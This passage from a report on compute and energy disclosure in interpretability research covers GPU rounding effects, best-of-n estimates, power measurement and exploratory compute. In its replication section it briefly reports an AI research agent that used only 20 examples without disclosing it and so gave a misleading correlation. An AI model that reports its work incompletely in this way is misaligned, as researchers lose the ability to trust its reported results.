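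Rounding differences between cards probably also affect features near a threshold. Many SAEs treat a feature as active only if its value exceeds a threshold. Just above 0.5, BF16 numbers go up in steps of about 0.004. If the threshold is 0.502, a feature whose value rounds to 0.500 on one card and 0.504 on another will be active only on the second. Other SAEs keep a fixed number of features per token, such as the 32 in Nainani and colleagues' study, and rounding could swap the 32nd and 33rd. The risk is greatest for claims about one feature on one word, or about which of two almost equal features matters more.

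Averages over many prompts are probably safer, because rounding errors that raise some values and lower others largely cancel. Yuan and colleagues found that over 90% of the reasoning model's answers on MATH500 diverged, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points, or about five problems out of 500. The 9.15 points on AIME'24 amount to about three problems out of 30. An interpretability result averaged over 30 prompts could be similarly fragile if each prompt counts as a success or a failure. Averaging also won't help if the error always goes in the same direction, as it might when someone sets a threshold using 32-bit activations and then applies it to 16-bit ones.

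Running everything in 32-bit numbers removes most of the problem, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles both memory use and run time. The 8-billion-parameter model would then need about 32 GiB and no longer fit on the 24 GB card. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the parameters in 16-bit numbers and converts them to 32-bit as each layer uses them. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast took 16.9 GiB for the 8-billion-parameter model and lowered the share of problems with different text to at most 0.51%. Cooper and colleagues' own method also fixes the order of addition in the main layers. Across 12 combinations of model and problem set, it left only one problem with different text.

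An output can change on a new card for reasons unrelated to the card. Cooper and colleagues found that one of their models inserts the current date into every prompt. When they spread a set of runs over two days, the change of date alone produced differences of up to 37.6% that looked like a hardware effect. A replicator who knows that the original study used the same card, number format and batch size can rule those out and look for other causes, such as the date.

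### How many settings the authors tried

A researcher who trains 50 SAEs with different settings and reports the best will usually report a higher score than one who trains five, even if both use the same method. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore proposed that authors report the score a reader could expect from the best of n attempts, for each n up to the number they made. They estimate it from the scores the authors already have:

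Expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the distinct scores v. P(V ≤ v) is the share of attempts that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. The term in brackets is the chance that the best of n random draws from these scores is v.

Suppose a researcher trains five SAEs with randomly chosen settings and gets scores of 60, 62, 65, 70 and 80 on some test. For n = 2, the chance that the better of two draws is 80 equals 1 − (4/5)², or 0.36. The chances for 70, 65, 62 and 60 are 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. Multiplying each score by its chance and adding the results gives an expected best score of 71.2.

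*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimate is too low on average when n is above 1. The formula draws with replacement, so it can pick the same attempt twice and miss a better one. The paper derives an unbiased version that averages the best score over every group of n different attempts. For n = 2, there are ten pairs, and their best scores average 72.2.

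| Attempts (n) | Estimate by the formula of Dodge and colleagues | Unbiased estimate of Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| 2 | 71.2 | 72.2 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| 5 | 76.3 | 80.0 |

If the researcher reports only the 80, the new method looks much better than a rival that scored 70 on its single attempt. But the new method's expected score from one attempt is 67.4, which is below the rival's score. The rival's 70 may have been lucky, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

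Dodge and colleagues found reversals like this in real comparisons. In one text classification task, a simple statistical model had the higher expected score with up to 10 attempts, and a neural network did better with more. They also estimated that it would take 55 attempts and about 18 GPU-days to match the published score of a question-answering model whose authors had not described how they chose its settings. The original authors may have needed less if they had good intuitions about which settings to try, but someone applying the model to new data would lack them.

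The correction by Tang and colleagues can also change which method ranks first. In a simulation based on real document classifiers, with 25 attempts each, the biased formula ranked the wrong method first for n between 20 and 25. They also found that resampling the scores, a common way to put error bars on the estimate, fails for large n. With 50 attempts, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

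Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, as when a computer picks the settings at random. In small interpretability studies, a researcher may instead look at one result before deciding what to try next. The formulas don't apply to that kind of search, though the number of attempts still gives a reader some sense of the effort. Interpretability researchers can also search over layers, prompts and ways of measuring an effect, and may not think of these as settings. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that in activation patching, the choice of metric can change which components rank as most important.

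The total time needed to repeat a result depends on both the number of attempts and the time per attempt. Dodge and colleagues made 50 attempts with each of several text classifiers on the same type of GPU. One classifier took 39 seconds to train and another took 6,815 seconds, so 50 attempts at those speeds would take about half an hour for the first and 95 hours for the second. If a paper doesn't give the number of attempts, a reader can sometimes estimate it from the hours. In the imagined disclosure at the start of this report, each training run took 5 hours and the unreported work took 26, enough for at most five more full runs. But those 26 hours could also have included many shorter attempts, so the estimate is a poor substitute for a reported count.

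### What actually breaks replications

The three arguments so far explain how missing compute information could hinder replication, but they don't show that it often does, and the best evidence on interpretability points mostly to other causes. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads an interpretability project, runs its code and works through a checklist. The researchers applied it to 30 projects. Ten were repositories by human researchers, and an AI research agent had produced the other 20. Half of the agent's projects attempted to replicate known results, and half investigated open questions.

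More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. The failures often came from loading the model, from environment problems such as missing packages, or from tensor shapes. A tensor is a grid of numbers, and code stops with an error if it tries to combine tensors whose dimensions don't match. Human-written code had such errors too. On average, the human-written repositories passed 78.9% of the checklist, and the two groups of AI-generated projects passed 75.0% and 75.7%.

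Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run, so the 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten findings were wrong or impossible to reproduce. The reproducibility checks also covered untidiness, such as code that repeats an earlier block, and MechEvalAgent and the human experts agreed about repeated code for only 30% to 40% of projects. In the AI-generated projects, the research agent corrected some errors a few lines after making them. Only one human expert reviewed each project, so it is hard to say how much two experts would have differed.

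Knowing the GPU and the run time would not have helped with the problems in two human-written repositories. One lacked the code for two sets of experiments that its paper reported. The other contained a notebook file that wouldn't open because its closing brackets were missing.

In a third case, an AI agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, and MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the work. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the agent had not disclosed, while MechEvalAgent used the full dataset. A reader who didn't know this might attribute the gap to different hardware. A reported run time for that step might have raised suspicion, because 20 examples take less time than a whole dataset. In a fourth project, the code switched to GPT-2 Medium when another model failed to load. A peak memory figure could have exposed the switch if the two models differed enough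 in size. In both cases, reading the code was a more reliable way to find the cause.

Bai and colleagues did not record which projects came with compute disclosures, so we can't tell from their study whether those projects were easier to repeat. The study also provides little evidence about feasibility, because a cloud company, Modal, gave them computing credits, which made them less likely to run out of memory than a student with one small GPU. Their human experts spent 3.35 hours on average evaluating a human-written repository, compared with 1 hour for an AI-generated replication. For a study whose experiments run in an hour, getting the code to work may take longer than running it.

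Rerunning code successfully may not settle a disagreement between studies. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that gave conflicting explanations of how the same kind of small network carries out a mathematical operation. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that both explanations were partly right and that differences in experimental method had prevented a direct comparison. Rerunning either study on identical hardware would most likely have reproduced its original conclusion.

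Lan and colleagues conclude that interpretability needs a way to audit experiments after publication. They propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticism, and use these to develop shared guidelines that anyone could challenge and revise. They also want tools that trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it. They acknowledge that the platform would depend on a community of users, which it doesn't yet have. In the body of their paper, they tabulate problems including hand-picked examples, missing baselines and correlations mistaken for causes, but they don't list unreported hardware or run times.

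Compute information would still matter for such audits. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could rerun the code from papers, much as MechEvalAgent does. Whoever sets up those reruns has to choose a GPU and a time limit for each job. If a paper doesn't report peak memory and run time, they may have to find both by trial and error, and a job that runs out of GPU memory could be mistaken for a failed replication.

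## How is the energy of a run on one GPU measured?

The energy of a run is its power draw added up over time. If a researcher reads the power P, in watts, every Δt seconds, then:

Energy in kilowatt-hours = Σ (P × Δt) ÷ 3,600,000

The power figure can come from the manufacturer's specification, the GPU's own sensor, software that also counts the processor and memory, or a meter at the wall socket. These methods cover different parts of the computer, so their totals can differ greatly even when each is accurate for the parts it covers.

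Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured several parts of one server at the same time. It had two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs with a limit of 600 watts each, and it ran a language model that worked through programming tasks. Their average readings show what each method would have given:

| What the method counts | Average power | Difference from the whole server |
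|---|---|---|
| Rated power of both GPUs | 1,200 W | −15% |
| GPU sensors | 785 W | −44% |
| GPU sensors, processors and memory | 1,132 W | −19% |
| Whole server | 1,406 W | |

The estimate based on rated power comes closest to the measured total here, but only because two errors partly cancel. It overstates the cards' energy use, since they drew about a third less than their limit, and it leaves out the energy used by the rest of the machine. The total comes from the server's built-in sensors, which Luo and colleagues did not check against an external meter.

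### Rated power multiplied by hours

This method needs only the GPU-hours and a specification sheet, so a reader can apply it to a paper that reports no energy. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the usual fallback when direct measurement isn't available.

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, tested the method on a workstation with an RTX 4090. For reference, Fischer placed a basic energy meter between the plug and the socket and pointed a camera at its display. The tests ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each. Multiplying the run time by a fixed 300 watts gave results from 40% too low for large models to 40% too high for small ones. The 300 watts came from an online tool, the ML Emissions Calculator, and the whole workstation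 drew as much as 534 watts. A different figure for the card would have changed all of these errors, so the 40% margin does not apply to rated power in general.

Multiplying a GPU's rated power by its utilisation doesn't give a reliable estimate of the power it draws. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured almost 3,000 training runs on six GPUs. When an A100 processed 128 texts at a time, it reached 28.1% of its peak arithmetic rate and drew 307 watts. With one text at a time, it reached only 0.4% but still drew 189 watts. It would have drawn about 4 watts if power were proportional to arithmetic rate. Four of the other five cards also drew roughly half to two-thirds as much power with one text as with 128, and the L4 drew 90% as much.

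The "GPU utilisation" that NVIDIA's monitoring tool displays is instead the share of time in which the GPU is running anything at all. With one text at a time, it was 40% to 55% on the NVIDIA cards. AMD's version of the figure stayed at 100% on the MI210 in every run. Enskat and Wiesner matched the power draw to within about 1% by fitting a separate line for each card, number format and batch size, but they needed power measurements to fit those lines.

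### The GPU's own sensor

Most NVIDIA cards measure their own power draw, which users can read with nvidia-smi, a command that comes with the driver. The current flows through a small resistor on the card. The voltage across the resistor gives the current, which is multiplied by the supply voltage to get the power.

Yang, Adámek and Armour tested this sensor on more than 70 GPUs in *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023). On some of them, they compared its readings with those of a meter wired between the power supply and the card. Under a steady load, the error was mostly within ±5%. NVIDIA's documentation at the time claimed ±5 watts, but for a card drawing 700 watts, a 5% error is 35 watts. NVIDIA seems to have changed its claim since then, because *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites the company's documentation for ±5%.

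On any one card, the error is a nearly constant percentage of the true power, so the sensor can still show which of two programs draws more. Comparisons between cards are less reliable. If one card's sensor reads 5% high and another's reads 5% low, two runs that use the same energy will appear to differ by about 10%.

Timing causes larger errors. On recent cards, the reading changes only about ten times a second, and the period it covers depends on the card and the option:

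- On an RTX 3090, the default reading is an average over the previous second, and the "instant" reading is an average over the previous 100 milliseconds.
- On an A100, the reading covers 25 milliseconds out of every 100, so the sensor ignores three-quarters of the run.
- On an H100, the default is an average over a second, but the "instant" reading covers only 25 milliseconds out of every 100.

The default power reading on cards like the RTX 3090 changed between driver versions, so a paper should report the driver version with its energy figure. On the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU reading included the CPU's power.

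One study ran nine workloads once each and added up the power sensor's readings. The resulting energy figures were off by 39% on average, and by up to 70%. The researchers then repeated each program 32 times in a row or for at least five seconds, in four trials with random pauses between them. They discarded the readings taken while the power was still rising and shifted the rest in time to match the GPU's activity. This reduced the average error to about 5%, nearly all of which came from the card's own fixed error.

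A training run of several hours already meets most of these conditions, since the first second or two barely affects the total. None of the tests covered the Blackwell generation, which includes the RTX 5090 and the cards Luo and colleagues used.

### Why short and bursty runs are hard to sample

A single patching test is much shorter than the gap between two sensor readings. An A800 at 40% utilisation would take about 4 milliseconds to run Gemma-2-2B over a 100-token prompt, so a sensor that updates every 100 milliseconds gives one reading for about 24 passes. If the reading is an average over a second, it also includes the card's activity before the passes began.

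Interpretability code often alternates between bursts of GPU work and pauses, for example while it saves activations or waits for an outside model to label a feature. Suppose a card repeatedly draws 300 watts for 25 milliseconds, then 100 watts for 75 milliseconds. Its true average is 150 watts. An A100's sensor would read 300 watts if its 25-millisecond window always fell on the burst, and 100 watts if it always fell in the pause. Reading the sensor more often would not help, because the card doesn't update the figure any faster.

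In a long run, the program's timing usually drifts relative to the sensor's, so the errors tend to average out. A run of a few seconds may be too short for this. When Yang and colleagues ran a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds on an A100, the error had a standard deviation of up to 30%. They reduced this to below 5% by inserting 25-millisecond delays at intervals, so that the sensor's window fell on different parts of the work.

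*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) measures short runs with the running total of energy use that NVIDIA cards also keep. A program reads this total at the start and end of a run and subtracts. It must wait for the GPU to finish before the second reading, because the CPU hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting. Yang and colleagues tested the power readings rather than this counter, so their error figures don't show how accurate the counter is, and it might have the same gaps on an A100.

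For activation patching, the practical way to find the energy of one test is to measure many tests together and divide the total by their number. Yang and colleagues recommend a minimum of five seconds, which is about 1,200 of the 4-millisecond passes.

### Software that adds the processor and memory

CodeCarbon is a free Python package that records power while a program runs. It reads the GPU's sensor, adds figures for the processor and memory, and converts the total to carbon emissions. On Intel processors it can use RAPL, a set of energy counters built into the chip. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) gives the counters' accuracy as about ±2 watts, depending on the workload. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* found no similar accuracy check for AMD processors.

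Reading such counters usually requires administrator rights, which a student on a university cluster may not have. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (Eimler, Erle and colleagues, 2026) reports that without them, CodeCarbon assumes the chip draws half its rated power. If the chip isn't in its tables, it uses a constant, such as 85 watts for a processor. An author who reports a CodeCarbon total should check which parts it measured and which it assumed.

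The tracking mode also affects the total. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) used the "process" mode, which estimates the power used by one program. The "machine" mode counts the whole system, including anyone else's jobs on a shared computer. When no one else is using the computer, the "machine" mode avoids estimating each program's share of the power.

Fischer found that CodeCarbon's estimates rose and fell with the wall meter's readings but were 20% to 30% too low. CodeCarbon leaves out the fans, the circuit board and the energy lost in the power supply. On the server that Luo and colleagues measured, these took 12% to 20% of the power, so software that measured the GPUs, processors and memory perfectly would still have missed that share.

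To correct a result that is 20% to 30% too low, a researcher would multiply it by 1.25 to 1.43. The 20% to 30% range comes from a single workstation, where the error depended on the type of job. When Fischer ran the image classifiers on the CPU alone, the errors were more than ten times as large in nearly all cases. The same correction is therefore unreliable for someone who patches a very small model without a GPU.

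### The wall meter and idle power

A meter at the socket measures all the energy drawn through the plug, including losses in the power supply. The meter Fischer used cost less than 10 euros, and Fischer assumed it was accurate without testing it. The method works for a desktop but not for one user's job on a shared cluster, where the operator would need power strips that measure each outlet.

Cheap meters can be too coarse for short runs. If the display changes in steps of 0.01 kilowatt-hours, a computer that draws 300 watts advances it one step every two minutes. A researcher can instead repeat the run for an hour and divide the total energy by the number of runs.

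The meter also counts the power the computer would have drawn while idle. Suppose a desktop draws 80 watts when idle and 400 watts during a ten-hour run. The run uses 4.0 kilowatt-hours in total, or 3.2 above idle. The total is the right figure if the computer is on only for the experiment. If it would have been on anyway, the 3.2 figure is closer to what the experiment added.

Subtracting idle power can even change which method looks more efficient. Say one method takes an hour at 400 watts on this desktop and another takes three hours at 150 watts:

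| | Total energy | Energy above idle |
|---|---|---|
| One hour at 400 W | 400 Wh | 320 Wh |
| Three hours at 150 W | 450 Wh | 210 Wh |

The slower method uses more energy in total but less above idle. Total energy is usually better for comparison, because the slower method also occupies the computer for longer. An author who subtracts idle power should also report the idle figure so that readers can add it back.

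The energy total for a run should include the energy used during pauses. The two GPUs in Luo and colleagues' server together drew about 800 watts while the model was generating text and about 150 watts while it waited for other programs. An interpretability job that holds two similar GPUs for an hour while an outside model labels features would use about 0.15 kilowatt-hours, not counting the rest of the server.

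### From the GPU to the data centre and the grid

For a job in a data centre, a researcher can estimate the full energy use from the GPU's share:

Facility energy = GPU energy × server overhead × PUE

Emissions = facility energy × carbon intensity

The server overhead is the whole server's energy divided by the energy of its GPUs. In Luo and colleagues' programming tests, it was 1,406 ÷ 785, or 1.79. Eimler and colleagues use a global average PUE of 1.5. With these values, the facility uses about 2.7 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour the GPUs use. At their figure of 384 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for the United States, that electricity emits about 1.03 kilograms.

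These formulas make it easy to count the same energy twice. A CodeCarbon total already includes the processor and memory, so multiplying it by 1.79 would make it far too high. A reading for the whole server needs to be multiplied only by the PUE.

Carbon intensity can change the result more than any of the measurement errors above. According to *Position*, Chiu's slides arguing for routine carbon reporting in machine learning, 1,000 GPU-hours emit about 6 kilograms in Quebec and 195 in Australia. But the figure Fischer uses for Germany, 380 grams per kilowatt-hour, is within about 1% of the American one. Carbon intensity also changes over time as the mix of power stations changes.

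### Why a desktop needs different factors

A PUE accounts for a data center's cooling and power distribution, so multiplying a desktop's energy by 1.5 would add 50% for equipment that an ordinary office doesn't have. The server overhead of 1.79 doesn't apply to a desktop either, because it comes from a server with two processors rated at 330 watts each and fans that draw an estimated 133 watts.

Eimler and colleagues, who write for researchers on AI in education, propose a "PUE-equivalent" for local machines. This is the computer's total energy use divided by that of its computing hardware, so it covers overhead including cooling and the monitor. Their program, TerraFlops, runs CodeCarbon and multiplies the resulting emissions by this factor. The factor is 1.60 when the computer uses less than 10% of its capacity and falls to 1.08 at high load. TerraFlops can also apply a cloud provider's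 fixed PUE to estimate what the same work would emit in a data centre.

A local factor makes sense because CodeCarbon leaves out part of the computer. But Eimler and colleagues don't present measurements that support 1.60 or 1.08, and they acknowledge that the values may be too low. Fischer's results suggest that the values are too low for busy machines. If the wall meter shows 100 watt-hours, CodeCarbon would give 70 to 80, and multiplying by 1.08 would raise this only to between 76 and 86. Correcting even the 20% shortfall that Eimler and colleagues cite from an earlier study would need a factor of 1.25.

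A wall meter measures everything plugged into it, so its reading needs no PUE-equivalent (a multiplier for overhead) for that equipment. Researchers without a meter can report the CodeCarbon figure, say that it is probably too low, and list any multiplier separately so that readers can undo it.

### A worked case on one RTX 5090

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, attached SAEs to a small image model and reduced the number of features that could be active from 500 to 50. By the end, 34.4% of the SAE's features were almost never active on dSprites, a simple set of images, and 62.7% were almost never active on Shapes3D, a more complex set. All the experiments ran on one RTX 5090, with three random seeds (different starting points for training) for each set of images.

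They state that the full set of experiments took approximately 14 hours of GPU time. They also give the time for each stage, which makes it possible to check the total:

| Runs | dSprites, per seed | Shapes3D, per seed | All six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 30 min | 35 min | 3.25 h |
| Extended training | 35 min | 43 min | 3.90 h |
| Comparison with a second method of enforcing sparsity | 30 min | 35 min | 3.25 h |
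| Total | 95 min | 113 min | 10.40 h |

The last row of runs assumes that the comparison repeated every stage and took as long as the main training. If the comparison reused the early stages, the total falls to about 9.3 hours. Either way, at least 3.6 of the 14 hours are unaccounted for.

Adding extended training for the second method would bring the total to 14.3 hours, close to the stated 14, but Roy and colleagues report extended training only for the main method. Scoring the SAEs could also account for some of the time. It isn't clear whether the 14 hours include an earlier round of results that Roy and colleagues mention.

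They give no energy figure, but the card's rated power can be used to calculate an upper limit on its energy use. PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* lists the card's total graphics power as 575 watts, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* calls this its de facto power limit. At 575 watts, the card would use 8.05 kilowatt-hours in 14 hours, or 6.0 kilowatt-hours in the 10.4 hours from the table.

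The card probably used less than this. Luo and colleagues' GPUs averaged 65% to 70% of their power limit when they ran one request at a time. At that rate, the RTX 5090 would have used 5.2 to 5.6 kilowatt-hours in 14 hours. This estimate is rough, because those were different GPUs and they weren't training an SAE. It also leaves out the rest of the computer. PC Gamer lists a 1,000-watt power supply as the requirement for a system with this card, and such a supply could deliver at most 14 kilowatt-hours in 14 hours.

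If the card used the maximum of 8.05 kilowatt-hours, generating its electricity would emit 3.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide in Germany. On an all-hydroelectric grid, it would emit 0.19 kilograms, based on Henderson and colleagues' figure of 24 grams per kilowatt-hour. Roy and colleagues don't say where the computer was, so a reader can't tell which figure is closer.

### Are the amounts too small to matter?

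The carbon footprint of a single-GPU study is a poor reason to report its energy, because a study of this size emits only 3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Training Llama 3.1 405B, the model with the highest emissions in Chiu's comparison, emitted 8,930 tonnes, as much as about 2.9 million such studies.

A better reason to measure energy is to compare methods. Two SAE designs might score equally well while one uses a third less energy, and neither run time nor FLOP count would reliably show this difference. Someone who later trains hundreds of SAEs with the more efficient design could save much more energy than the original study used.

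To compare the energy use of two methods, researchers should run both on the same card, because the sensor errors of two cards can differ by 10%. They should also use sensible batch sizes. When Luo and colleagues raised the load on their server from one request per second to 16, it processed more requests together and the energy per token fell to less than a third. A steering method tested on one prompt at a time could therefore look three times as wasteful as an equally efficient method tested in batches.

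Eimler and colleagues suggest combining energy and quality in one score by dividing a model's training emissions by its accuracy. They admit that this probably favors undertrained models. A model that reaches 50% accuracy after emitting 1 gram scores 2 grams, while one that reaches 90% after emitting 10 grams scores 11.1 grams and looks over five times worse. Reporting energy and accuracy separately avoids this problem.

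Chiu also argues, correctly, that the field has no baselines for tracking its total use over time, but this is a weaker reason for small studies to measure energy. A thousand studies like the one on the RTX 5090 would use at most about 8 megawatt-hours on their cards and emit about 3 tonnes in Germany, a tiny fraction of one large training run. Researchers could also estimate the total from GPU-hours and rated power. Measured energy would improve that estimate, particularly if most cards draw well below their limits, because the errors then wouldn't cancel.

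If a paper gives the energy in kilowatt-hours and the country where the computer was, a reader can calculate the emissions there or on any other grid. Chiu therefore goes too far in comparing leaving out carbon with reporting accuracy but not the test set. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* leaves carbon out of its results because all the runs used the same grid, so the emissions were the energy multiplied by a constant.

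## Should failed and exploratory runs be counted?

Authors should count failed and exploratory runs, but separately from the runs behind the published results. Someone replicating the study needs to know the compute for the published runs alone, because the paper already tells them which settings to use. A funder deciding the size of a grant needs the project total, including failed and exploratory runs. So does a newcomer planning a similar study, who will have failed runs of their own.

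In the imagined disclosure at the start of this report, replicating the results takes 34 GPU-hours, but the whole project used 60. A student who booked 34 GPU-hours for a new study of the same kind would probably run out before finishing. If the paper only answered "yes" to the NeurIPS question about extra compute, the student would not know how much more to book.

Reporting exploratory hours helps newcomers plan, because those who see only the compute needed for replication will tend to leave failed and exploratory runs out of their budgets. The hours depend heavily on who did the work, though. An experienced researcher may need three pilots where a beginner needs thirty, so one team's total is only a rough guide for another.

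### The Olmo 3 accounts

The fullest account of exploratory compute comes from a project far larger than any single-GPU study. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the compute behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The project used 8.34 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s. Development took 6.85 million of these, or 82.2%. It covered searches for good settings, failed runs, tests of data mixtures, and ablations, which change or remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. The final training runs took the other 1.49 million. In an earlier study of models with up to 13 billion parameters, Morrison and other colleagues had put development at about 50%.

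The two percentages make the change look smaller than it was. If s is the development share, then:

Development hours per final hour = s ÷ (1 − s)

A share of 50% means one hour of development for each hour of final training, and a share of 82.2% means 4.6 hours.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages, since each stage needs its own experiments. Their figures by stage, with some stages combined, are:

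| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training on selected data, and choice of data mix | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers and preferences | 23,000 | 344,000 | 93.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% |

The extra stages explain only part of the increase. Pretraining alone had 2.2 hours of development for each hour of final runs, while the earlier study, which concentrated on pretraining, found about one. The team therefore seems to have experimented more within pretraining too.

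The researchers calculated energy by recording each GPU's power at least several times a second, then multiplying by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. Development used 80.9% of the GPU energy, slightly less than its share of the hours, so an hour of development used about 8% less energy than an hour of final training. They don't explain how they sorted runs into development and final training, so it's unclear, for example, how they classified the hours a final run lost to a crash.

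The 82.2% also leaves out about 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team spent generating training data on a supercomputer with AMD chips. Hours on the two kinds of chip aren't comparable, but emissions can be added together for a rough comparison. Final training emitted 647 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, development 2,757 and data generation 675. Development's share of emissions is 68% if all the data generation was for the final models, and 84% if all of it was experimental.

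An estimate by Denain and Wu of Epoch AI supports Morrison and colleagues. It puts final training runs at 10% to 23% of research compute spending at three large AI companies. Denain and Wu based the estimate on company finances, so it measures money rather than hours and covers everything a company tried, including work unrelated to the models it released.

### A third of the hours in LinMix

In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) trained thousands of very small language models on different data mixes, then used the results to choose a mix for larger models. The reported experiments took about 34,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA GH200 chips. The team estimates that the whole project took about 51,000 GPU-hours, about a third of which went to preliminary work and failed jobs.

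The 34,000 hours can be checked against the times reported for each type of run. The small models took about 6,600 hours and the larger ones about 25,100, which leaves about 2,300 for evaluation. The other 17,000 hours are not broken down this way. The project total is exactly 1.5 times the reported figure, which may be a coincidence due to rounding. If the total was instead estimated with a rule of thumb, the one-third share was assumed rather than measured.

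At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the reported experiments would cost $68,000 and the whole project $102,000. A grant based on the reported hours would run out two-thirds of the way through the project.

Someone replicating the study might spend far less than $68,000, because they could test the main idea on a small scale. Training 512 of the smallest models takes about 100 GPU-hours, and training one model with a billion parameters takes 233. Doing both would use about 1% of the reported compute, plus some evaluation. We can calculate this because Baniecki and colleagues report the time per run as well as the total.

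### What four interpretability studies disclose

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether SAE features combine simply, so that the features active for "shovel" stay active for "yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of them. All the experiments ran on one machine with four RTX 3090 cards. The itemised times add up to about 10 days, and preliminary experiments took about another week. That week does not include the experiments reported under the heading "Preliminary Studies", which are counted in the 10 days.

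The preliminary experiments took seven of the 17 days, or 41%, but that is their share of GPU-hours only if they used the same number of GPUs as the reported experiments. Bolik and colleagues don't state how many they used. The exploratory share was 15% if the preliminary work ran on one GPU and the reported work on four, and 73% if those numbers were reversed. The total could be from about 410 to 1,640 GPU-hours.

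*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), which tests transcoders whose features can only be on or off, reports an estimated 500 A100-hours and another 100 for preliminary experiments. The preliminary experiments therefore made up 17% of the total. However, the runs used a mix of A40, A100 and H100 cards, and the paper doesn't explain how it converted them all to A100-hours. Single training runs took 3 to 15 hours on machines with four or eight GPUs. A 15-hour run on all eight would take 120 GPU-hours, more than the whole preliminary total, so the preliminary runs must have been shorter or used fewer cards.

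Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) estimate that the numbers reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* took 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours, excluding exploratory runs. This helps someone replicating the results, but a newcomer can't use it to work out how much compute the whole project took. They searched for learning rates by hand, so there must have been some exploratory runs. They also evaluated 13 published transcoders trained by other people. Neither the estimate nor the project's total compute includes that training, but someone studying a model with no published transcoders would have to train their own.

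*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SAE that works with different numbers of active features. It reports about 20 GPU-days on an H100, including preliminary experiments. A funder can see that the project used about 480 GPU-hours, but someone replicating the work can't tell how many of those hours went to preliminary experiments.

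The rules for estimating compute from earlier in this report help a little. The paper describes at least 13 SAEs, each with 65,536 features and trained on a billion tokens from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. An A800 at 40% utilisation would need about 10 hours for each, or 130 hours in all, and an H100 should be faster. The remaining 350 hours could have gone to evaluation, slow code or pilots, which Balagansky and colleagues could have clarified by reporting one more number.

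| Study | Reported runs | Exploratory runs | Exploratory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniecki and colleagues | 34,000 GH200-hours | 17,000 GH200-hours | 33% |
| Bolik and colleagues | 10 days, four-GPU machine | 7 days, same machine | 41% (15% to 73%) |
| *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* | 500 A100-hours | 100 A100-hours | 17% |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours | Not stated | Unknown |
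| Balagansky and colleagues | Not separated | Not separated | Unknown |

### Why the Olmo share does not carry over

The gaps in this table can't be filled reliably by assuming that every project matches the best-documented exploratory share, 82%. For Shabalin and Piotrowski's study, that share would give a project total of 5,600 to 6,700 GPU-hours, while the 17% from *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* would give 1,200 to 1,450. Shabalin and Piotrowski's paper gives no basis for choosing between these estimates.

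The main problem is that the Olmo share measures something different. Olmo 3's product is a set of trained models, so Morrison and colleagues count every ablation and data test as development, even if its result is published. In an interpretability paper, ablations and comparisons are often the results. If LinMix's product were a single 4-billion-parameter model, which takes 1,700 GPU-hours to train, the other 49,300 hours would count as development and its development share would be 97% instead of 33%.

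The projects are also structured differently. Morrison and colleagues describe at least six cycles of development in the Olmo 3 pipeline, and the final runs range from under 200 GPU-hours to more than a million. A typical single-GPU study has many runs of similar size, and the researcher may decide only afterwards which of them count as results.

The three shares in the table aren't a substitute, because all three are based on estimates and teams that tracked their pilots may differ from those that didn't. The shares do suggest that the compute used for exploratory work in a small study can range from a minor addition to nearly as much as the reported work used.

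### Why the hours are hard to count

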